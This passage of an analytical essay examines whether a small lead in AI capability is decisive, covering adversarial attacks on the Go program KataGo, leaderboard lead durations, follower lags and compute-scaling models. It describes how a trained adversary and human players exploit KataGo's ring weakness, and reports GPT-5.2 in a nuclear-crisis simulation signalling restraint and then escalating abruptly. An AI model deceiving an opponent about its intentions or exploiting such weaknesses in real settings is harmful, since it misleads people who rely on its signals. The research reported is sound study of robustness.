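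The attack depended on access to KataGo. Without further training, the same adversary won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. People could adapt the strategy to other opponents more easily than the software did. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be almost certain to win.

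### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022, and later versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this and two other defences would hold against new attacks. They trained the adversary further against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023, and it won 65 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Another version won 56 per cent against a network from May 2024 using 65,536 visits. They also found a different attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

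Another defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, they trained a defender to beat the latest attacker, then an attacker to beat the improved defender. By the end, the defender beat every attacker it had trained against, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much computation as the defender. An attacker from outside the arms race won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, after using less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The defence therefore helped, because attacks took more computation and were less reliable against a defender that searched deeply.

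Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the design of KataGo's neural network was to blame by replacing it with a vision transformer. The new program played at the level of top professionals but lost 78 per cent of games to an adapted ring attack. They concluded that training by self-play is a likely cause, though they did not prove it.

Defending against an attack that stayed the same was easy in every case, but none of the defences stopped a newly trained one. Tseng and colleagues proposed using methods that maintain a varied population of players to train against a much larger collection of attacks, or updating the defender while the attacker is still learning. They tested neither proposal.

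### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

Which system is better can also depend on the conditions under which the two sides meet. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. On every turn, each model declared an intention and chose an action without seeing the other side's choice. The action could differ from the declaration, and the options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

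Some of the scenarios had a deadline and others could run for up to 40 turns. The games between different models went as follows:

| Pairing | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 v GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 v Gemini 3 Flash | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash v GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 |

Neither column contains a cycle, so each setting had a best model. Without deadlines the order was Claude, Gemini, GPT, and with them it was GPT, Claude, Gemini. Payne attributes the reversal to a change in how GPT-5.2 played. In the open-ended games it signalled restraint and acted accordingly, so its opponents escalated without much risk. When it was losing and time was running out, it escalated abruptly, after its opponents had come to expect restraint.

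The samples are tiny, and one cell of the table is a single game. If Claude and GPT had been evenly matched in both settings, two 3–0 sweeps in opposite directions would occur about 3 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the three pairings would show a complete reversal is about 9 per cent. To represent accidents, the simulation also randomly replaced some choices with more aggressive ones, and 86 per cent of games had at least one accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice further. Payne adds that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other differences between scenarios. The result is weak evidence about these three models, but it is a good reason to test military AI under several kinds of time pressure.

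### Which games separate strong models from weak ones

A much larger tournament allows firmer conclusions, although its games are less like war. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new two-player card games with betting, so that language models cannot have memorised how to play them. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. The tournament began in spring 2026, and in September the team added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

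The gap between the strongest and weakest models was wider in games with more possible situations, and in games where the value of a move depended heavily on what would happen later in the deal. Shadarevian and colleagues call this dependence temporal contingency. The gap was about 1.8 chips per game in the third of the games with the least temporal contingency, 3.0 in the middle third and 5.0 in the highest third. On the eight hardest games overall, it was 1.7 times as large as on the full set, or 1.35 times after adjusting for the higher stakes in those games.

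The gap narrowed in games where the right move depended more on the opponent. The models had little opportunity to show skill at adapting to an opponent, because every match was a single deal and they had no memory of earlier ones. A military campaign requires long planning, which on this evidence would favour the stronger system, but it also depends heavily on the particular enemy. Single deals of cards cannot show which would matter more over months of fighting.

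The tournament showed little sign of cycles. In 41 of the 47 pairs of models that met, the higher-ranked model came out ahead, and the six exceptions were small enough to be chance. On the 27 games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve exactly, five frontier models broke even against perfect play, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. The best models may therefore already play simple games almost perfectly. The hardest games, where the models differed most, were too large to solve.

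None of this shows that a marginal lead is decisive. The four highest-ranked models scored between 0.63 and 0.72 chips per game above the average, too close to establish which is best. Relative strength also varied from game to game. Shadarevian and colleagues estimated that, with one very weak model left out, this variation was about two-thirds as large as the variation in overall strength, though the estimate is very uncertain.

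They also had models play against fixed computer programs, with and without a description of the program's strategy. The description improved the models' results by about 0.72 chips per game, with a plausible range from 0.19 to 1.30. GPT-6 Astra, the highest-ranked model, exceeded the average in the main tournament by the same amount. Good information about an opponent's methods might therefore make up for a considerable difference in general ability.

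### When a leader can escape cycles

A defender of the strong claim can reply that cycles only matter between near-equals. Suppose A is 30 Elo points stronger than B in general, and B is 30 points stronger than C, but style gives A an extra 100 points against B, B an extra 100 against C, and C an extra 100 against A. A then wins 68 per cent of games against B, and B wins 68 per cent against C. C is 60 points weaker than A in general but gains 100 from style, so C wins 56 per cent of games against A. If we double the differences in general strength, A's lead over C grows to 120 points, which is more than C gains from style, and A beats everyone.

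The arithmetic is right, and the GENSTRAT ranking suggests that differences in strength usually outweigh differences in style when neither side has studied the other. But this supports a weaker claim than Payne's, which was that even a marginal advantage might be decisive. When the margin is small enough, style can easily decide the result. KataGo also shows that a program with a huge lead in general strength can lose to an opponent built to exploit a specific weakness.

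A leader can prepare for such opponents by training against many of them at once. A player trained only against rock learns to play paper. Training against paper then produces scissors, and training against scissors leads back to rock. Training against all three together breaks the cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if the training population contains every strategy in one layer of the top, anything that beats the whole population must belong to a higher layer. In their simulations of real games, small populations cycled, while those above a critical size reached the strongest strategy in almost every experiment. DeepMind used a related method to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in a league that included players trained to find weaknesses.

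The guarantee holds only if the population covers all the relevant styles, and in a complex game a developer has no practical way to check that it does. In the nine-round arms race in Go, for example, all the attackers used some form of the ring and looked much alike to a human, but training against earlier forms did not fully protect the defender from the next one.

More computing power would help a leader, because it could support a larger and more varied population. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them. Even so, Wang and colleagues needed only about a seventh of KataGo's training computation to beat it, so a rival with far fewer resources could still be dangerous.

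The reply works best if the leader also keeps its system from rivals and changes it often, so that they can't practise against a fixed version. Secrecy helps less, however, when everyone builds systems in a similar way. After the attack on KataGo became public, human players used the ring against several other leading Go programs, including FineArt, whose developer, Tencent, has never published its code.

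## How large the leads in AI have been and how long they last

Secrecy and frequent changes help a leader only while it is still ahead. Payne's argument holds only if the best system stays best long enough for its owner to use the advantage. Several organisations have scored the major language models since 2023, so there is now a public record of how long leads last. The scores cover general-purpose models, not weapons, so they show how quickly rivals close a gap in AI but not how much that gap would help in a fight.

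### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single test is a poor measure of a lead over several years, because models of very different ability may all score near zero when the test is new, and their successors may all score near 100 per cent two years later. Combining tests is also difficult, because few models have been run on all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses both problems by putting models and tests on one numerical scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach.

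Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark, or standard test, has a difficulty D and a slope α. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 145.4 to 147.4, its expected score rises from 50 to 54 per cent on WeirdML and from 50 to 60 per cent on ARC-AGI.

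Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores, and gives each model a central estimate and a 90 per cent interval. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful.

Epoch AI noted that, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. On that conversion, a model 2 points ahead can handle tasks about a third longer, and one 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

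### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. By the summer of 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 more times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

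These are changes of model, however, and a company can overtake itself. The scores that Epoch AI published with its finding allow a comparison between each leader and the best model that any other company had released by then:

| Model in first place | Released | Best model from another company | Lead in ECI points | Days until the next leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 3.0 | 23 |
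| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.0 | 47, if Claude Fable 5 overtook it |

On these estimates, OpenAI was in first place for about six months with four models, none of which led for more than eight weeks. Its lead was never large, and at one point was almost zero. Even GPT-5.5 Pro's 5-point lead in April, equivalent to perhaps a doubling of the time horizon, had almost disappeared by 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

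It is unclear whether Fable 5 really took the lead. Epoch AI first gave it 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro 160, as ProPakistani reported at the time. In the later table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and Fable 5 has 161.0. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when new results come in, so two models can swap places without either changing. The two models' intervals are also nearly identical, at 158 to 170 and 158 to 169. Some of that width probably reflects uncertainty about the scale above 150, which would move both scores together, so the order may be a little more certain than the overlap suggests. But better data would surely reverse some of the 17 lead changes counted.

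### Who was first in November 2026

In September GPT-6 Astra led the ECI by two points, scoring 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November the two highest models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

On a second index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best model's lead over any other company's model went from nearly 5 points in June to zero in early September and 3 points in November. Fable 5 led in June with 64.9 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In early September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were level on 53. In November, Fable 5.2 led with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*), followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. The scores themselves can't be compared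 between months, because the company keeps replacing old tests with harder ones.

Individual models drop quickly in the rankings. GPT-6 Astra was joint first in early September and no better than fifth ten weeks later. By then OpenAI also had a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, that matched it for about 15 per cent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was third on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, although the model itself had not become any worse.

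Which model is first also depends on the test. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was 3 points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering but set a record in mathematics. In November Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first overall but GPT-6.2 Astra first in robotics and in building 3D environments. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, although they considered it bad at software engineering.

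An armed force that wanted "the best algorithm" would have had to choose what it should be best at. It might also have found both leaders inadequate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### How far behind the followers are

The lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. Researchers usually calculate it by finding how long before a follower's release a leading model first scored as high. Several have done this for open-weight models and for Chinese models, which in 2026 include most of the strongest open-weight ones.

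In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months. It put the average for the period since January 2026 at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further comparisons, including one on interpreting photographs of furniture assembly.

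| Follower | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 8 points |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
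| Chinese models, since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

These figures don't show a clear trend. The general lag grew by a month, while the lag AISI measured on cyber tasks fell below the 6 to 10 months it had found through most of 2025. Results on cyber tasks can't be generalized to other abilities, and even the two cyber measures use different tests. Whether leads should widen or narrow as spending grows depends partly on the measure.

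Epoch AI reports a longer average lag for Chinese models than for open-weight ones. This seems to be mainly because the average for Chinese models goes back to 2023, when other developers were slow to match GPT-4. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open-weight model matched it for more than a year, until Meta released Llama-3-405B.

A short lag in time can hide a large gap in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2, with 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then Fable 5 had 60 points. A state that relied on GLM-5.2 would have faced an opponent with Fable 5, not GPT-5.4, so the 9-point gap matters more to Payne's claim than the 3.4-month lag.

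Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* puts the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March. The percentage compares ratings on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. Like Elo ratings, these ratings have an arbitrary zero, so a percentage of them has no natural meaning. At ratings of around 1,500, 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That lead is narrow, but it measures how much people like the answers, and two models that voters like almost equally can still differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

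### How followers catch up

Followers can close a gap without repeating all of the leader's research, most simply by reading what the leader has published. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in 2017. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and a description of how it had trained them. Leading companies now publish much less about their best models, which should slow the spread of their methods, but a method has to get out only once for followers to use it.

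Researchers also take knowledge with them when they leave, so a leader cannot rely on keeping what they know. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later the two companies were trading first place. Anthropic also needed enormous amounts of money and computing power, so its rise does not show that expertise alone is enough.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this openly when it trained smaller models on R1's answers, and in one comparison this worked better than training the small model the way R1 was trained. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but it evidently takes the threat seriously, since Artificial Analysis reports that Fable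 5 came with new safeguards against distillation.

Copying a leading model's answers, known as distillation, has limits because the copier can learn only from the answers the model gives. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on finding and exploiting software flaws, it did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why it was so far behind. A model that has learned from ordinary conversations could do well on a general index but lack skills that those conversations rarely contain, and safeguards against cyber misuse would widen that gap further.

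Theft is the hardest channel to assess because successful thieves keep their thefts secret. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit firms in China. The case shows that people steal such secrets, but not that the theft helped anyone catch up. A trained model's weights would be far more valuable to a thief because they would provide the finished system at once.

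Finally, knowing that something can be done helps other companies catch up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company kept most of the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model, R1, four months later, whereas open-weight developers had needed a year or more to match GPT-4. R1 wasn't fully level with the best closed models, and DeepSeek may already have been working on something similar. Still, a company that has seen a rival succeed can commit its researchers to one approach with much less risk of wasting their time.

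A model that trails the leader can sometimes exploit flaws the leader discovers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, PYMNTS reports. Fixes for such flaws may become public before users receive them. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. That model is some six months behind the frontier and might not have found the original flaws itself.

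### What the public rankings leave out

These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading developers do not release everything they have. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners had already been using it to find and fix bugs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other causes may have contributed, but if Mythos accounts for most of the increase, a restricted model was changing computer security while the public was comparing weaker models.

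Companies also sell the same model in stronger and weaker forms. Claude Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards, which can pass questions on subjects such as biology or cybersecurity to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8 per cent of its tasks, so part of Fable 5's score came from the older model. Through Anthropic's API, the safeguards could also make the model refuse a question, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure. The evaluators could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

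OpenAI likewise restricted GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions, and it sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic did the same with its November models. It gives Mythos 5.2 a score of 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific research, against 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis later ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on that test, but it compared it with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, not Mythos 5.2. Outsiders cannot tell from these results which company has the better system for scientific work.

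Tests also become worse at separating models as the models' scores approach 100 per cent. On ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, an improvement from 145 to 150 on the ECI raises a model's expected score from 48 to 72 per cent. An equal improvement from 161 to 166 raises it only from about 96 to 99 per cent. Anyone who looked at ARC-AGI alone would conclude that the leader's advantage had almost disappeared. The ECI avoids this problem as long as Epoch AI keeps finding harder tests.

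Developers can also tune models to score well on popular tests. Epoch AI points to some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, public benchmarks understate how far those models lag. Comparisons on private tests have found lags almost twice as long, but those results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside services that can make them perform worse.

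If OpenAI and Anthropic each hold back a stronger model than they sell, the actual gap between them could be larger or smaller than the public one, or even reversed, so hidden models do not necessarily make first place more secure than it looks. Public rankings are most likely to understate both companies' lead over open-weight developers who release everything, since those developers have no stronger model in reserve.

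### One leader or a small group

First place can pass from one company to another every seven weeks while the same few companies stay ahead of everyone else. Globaia, which presents Epoch AI's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record moved to a different company. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies at the top of the two indexes between November 2025 and November 2026. The group just behind them is larger. Artificial Analysis reports that six companies had models above 50 points on its index in July 2026. The high-frequency trading firms that Aquilina and colleagues studied competed in much the same way. Six firms won most of the races, but none won consistently.

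A market like this is concentrated in a few developers with a durable lead over the others, whereas Payne's distinction between the best algorithm and the rest implies a single leader. A company in the leading group that loses first place can expect to be close behind and may well regain it within months. A company outside the group has to catch up with several rivals at once while they keep improving.

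The difference matters more for states than for companies. Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. If the American government can always use the best of these models, competition among American companies does not weaken its position, and a series of seven-week leads adds up to an unbroken national lead. But if the government depends on a single supplier, or the best supplier refuses to work with it, it may have to use a weaker model and lose some or all of that lead.

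## Whether outspending rivals keeps the gap open

The leading AI companies spend far more on compute than most of their rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Outspending rivals may not keep widening a company's lead, because rivals also benefit from cheaper chips and better training methods, and the leader may get less improvement from each additional dollar.

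The cost of training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that this kind of progress lets more developers afford any given level of performance, but also gives every developer, including the richest, more performance for the same money. A follower can therefore reach the old frontier after the leader has moved past it. Whether the gap shrinks depends on how performance rises with compute.

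### A follower with a fixed budget

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the gap eventually shrinks. They compare two developers who both start with $1,000. The follower spends the same amount every year, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Better chips give both 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each calculation worth 2.8 times as much. Effective compute, the amount of calculation adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the follower, without any increase in spending, and about 14-fold for the leader.

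Performance in this model is the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. In experiments, loss falls with compute C according to

L = A·C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With α at 0.155, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above L₀, so each reduction is smaller than the last.

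If a and b are the yearly growth factors of the follower and the leader, and both start with effective compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

A(a^t·C₀)^(−α) − A(b^t·C₀)^(−α)

At first the leader's extra compute widens the gap. Later the leader has almost no removable loss left while the follower is still improving, so the gap narrows. The gap is largest after ln(ln b / ln a) / (α ln(b/a)) years, which is a little over three years on these figures.

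The timing depends heavily on α. An older estimate of 0.057 moves the peak to about ten years. Evidence from real models was mixed. Among models with similar, low prices, the best scores on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, were rapidly approaching the best scores of any model. But when Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared models by size, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

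### Why the answer depends on the measure

A year later, a larger team that included all three qualified the argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that the gap between the same two developers closes on some measures of performance and stays open on others.

A bounded measure has a limit that no system can pass, such as 100 per cent correct. An unbounded measure has no such limit. Let P(C) be the performance that a developer gets from effective compute C, and suppose that P changes smoothly and that more compute never lowers it. The gap closes if, for any growth factors b > a > 1,

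P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

If P is bounded, the gap always closes, because both developers keep improving toward the same limit, even if the leader gets near it much sooner.

If P is unbounded, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

This is because the logarithms of the two developers' compute are, after many years, roughly t·log a and t·log b, so their ratio settles at log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so the leader keeps a fixed lead on a measure that grows exactly as log log C. The lead keeps growing on a measure that grows faster than that and disappears on one that grows more slowly.

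This result assumes that the rate at which P rises with log log C eventually either only increases or only decreases. Otherwise P could rise in rare jumps. It could then grow slowly enough on average to pass the test, yet there would still be a gap whenever the leader had made the latest jump and the follower had not.

The function log log C grows very slowly. Squaring the compute of a very large training run, from 10^26 operations to 10^52, raises it only from 4.1 to 4.8. Few practical measures seem likely to grow without limit but more slowly than this, so whether outspending rivals keeps the gap open usually depends on whether the measure has a limit.

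The same ability can have both kinds of measure. A chess program cannot win more than 100 per cent of its games against the human world champion, and by that measure a program on a cheap phone is now as good as one on the best machine. A program's strength relative to other programs may keep rising long after it reaches that limit.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers' systems both fail at 40 per cent of tasks of some kind. The error rate is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.154, so halving it takes about 90 times as much effective compute. The follower's effective compute grows 6-fold a year and the leader's 18-fold. These are round figures, somewhat higher than those of Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson.

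| Years | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Gap in success rate | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 points | 1.0 |
| 1 | 30.4% | 25.6% | 4.7 points | 1.2 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 10.5% | 7.0 points | 1.7 |
| 5 | 10.1% | 4.3% | 5.7 points | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.1 points | 5.4 |

The gap in success rate peaks at 7 points after just under three years and has mostly closed after ten. The ratio of error rates, however, grows by about 18 per cent a year indefinitely. After ten years, a customer who tries each system on a few tasks would probably see no difference, but over thousands of tasks the follower's system would make five times as many mistakes. The follower's lag also grows, from 1.9 years at year five to 3.8 years at year ten.

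Task length behaves like the ratio of error rates. Suppose that a task has n steps, that a system fails each step with probability ε, and that a single failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n, so the system finishes half of all tasks with

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

steps when ε is small. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this calculation to argue that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks that a system can finish, once its accuracy is already high.

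If the error rates in the table applied to single steps, the follower's system could handle tasks of about 7 steps after five years, and the leader's about 16. After ten years, the follower's could handle 27 steps and the leader's 148. Real systems don't follow the formula exactly, because their accuracy changes during a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes. These differences affect how fast task length grows, but give no obvious reason to expect a limit.

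### When the better system takes the whole prize

Payne's claim is about rewards that depend on which side's system is better. Fogelson and colleagues say that their framework cannot model these positional rewards, because P depends on one developer's compute, while a rank depends on everyone's. They add that the leader may keep winning the whole reward as performance converges, because it is still slightly ahead. In the example, a government that gave a contract each year to the most accurate system would choose the leader after ten years, as it did after one.

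Chance can reduce this effect, but how much depends on the rules. Suppose that both systems attempt the same task, with independent errors. A system wins the prize if it alone succeeds, and the two share it if both succeed or both fail. Under these rules, the leader's advantage shrinks towards zero as the performance gap does. The leader can expect about 53 per cent of the prize after three years but only 51 per cent after ten, because by then both systems nearly always succeed.

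Now suppose that the leader and follower replay ties until one of them wins. The leader wins 64 per cent of these contests after three years and 85 per cent after ten. By year ten, mistakes are rarer, so a contest takes 34 rounds on average instead of 4, but the follower is more than five times as likely as the leader to make the next mistake. Under these rules, draws don't protect the follower as they protected Stockfish against AlphaZero.

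In some games, more training compute directly raises a program's chance of winning. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of a board. Over most of the compute range, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a similar steady relationship between compute and playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

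Jones compares this result to a lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same relationship, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo points, as a baseline for judging AI agents. In such a lottery, a leader whose advantage in compute triples every year wins 75 per cent of the time after one year and 96 per cent after three.

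An advantage in compute can be nearly decisive for a while and then stop mattering once programs play a game perfectly. The best Hex programs played perfectly on boards of up to nine by nine, so more compute could not improve their play there.

### How far the assumptions hold

The follower in these models never raises its spending, but many real rivals do. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that the overall gap in compute between American and Chinese developers has not changed much. If the leader in the example always had ten times the follower's effective compute, and each developer's compute grew 18-fold a year, the ratio of their error rates would stay at 1.4 and the lag at just under ten months. The follower would never catch up on an unbounded measure, but it would not fall proportionally further behind.

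Followers can also shorten the lag through invention, copying or distillation. Epoch AI argues that invention probably favours richer companies, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and that richer companies can also copy poorer rivals. Distillation helps the follower more, and might make up for a several-fold difference in compute, though probably not a tenfold one. If it reduced the effective compute gap to threefold, the lag in the example would be about four and a half months. Open-weight models had a similar lag in early 2026, but these figures are so rough that the match may be a coincidence.

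The follower also depends on progress in algorithms that everyone shares. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. In that time, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5, or roughly threefold a year, close to the rate in the original model. Some developers also got far more than others out of the same compute, by a factor of up to 61 among smaller models.

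These private advantages mattered less at the frontier, where compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The top model's training compute had grown almost 5,000-fold, far more than any gain in efficiency. The result relies mainly on one test and on data that end in early 2025, but it suggests that secret methods and ingenuity can't substitute for spending for long.

Better algorithms may also help developers more if they already have more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with the transformer and with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach one level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolate to a gain of more than 300-fold at 2023 compute budgets, although those were vastly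 larger than any in their experiments.

If algorithms generally work this way, a small developer's effective compute grows more slowly than the models assume. Bounded measures would still converge, but much later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which new algorithms help only those with enough compute to exploit them. The effective compute of a follower with a fixed budget would then eventually grow only as fast as its chips improve. If they improve 1.4-fold a year, the follower would need more than 13 years to halve its error rate, instead of two and a half.

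The leader cannot triple its spending indefinitely either. If a training run costs $300 million now, five years of tripling would raise the cost to $73 billion, and ten years to about $18 trillion. Fogelson and colleagues note that continued growth depends on revenue keeping up. They also prove that if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, the gap eventually closes on the same measures, but takes longer to do so. If the leader in the example stopped raising its spending after five years, it would keep 243 times the follower's compute and a lead of about three years, but neither would grow further.

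A result about the distant future is also little guide to the next few years. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's measurements of task length. They imagine a follower that was level with the frontier when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and has since advanced 55 per cent as fast. On the figures they use, the gap in success rate on four-minute tasks peaks at about 10 percentage points in early 2025. On one-hour tasks it peaks at 34 points in late 2026, and on four-hour tasks at 47 points around the start of 2028. They call these estimates stylised, and faster progress at the frontier would bring the dates forward.

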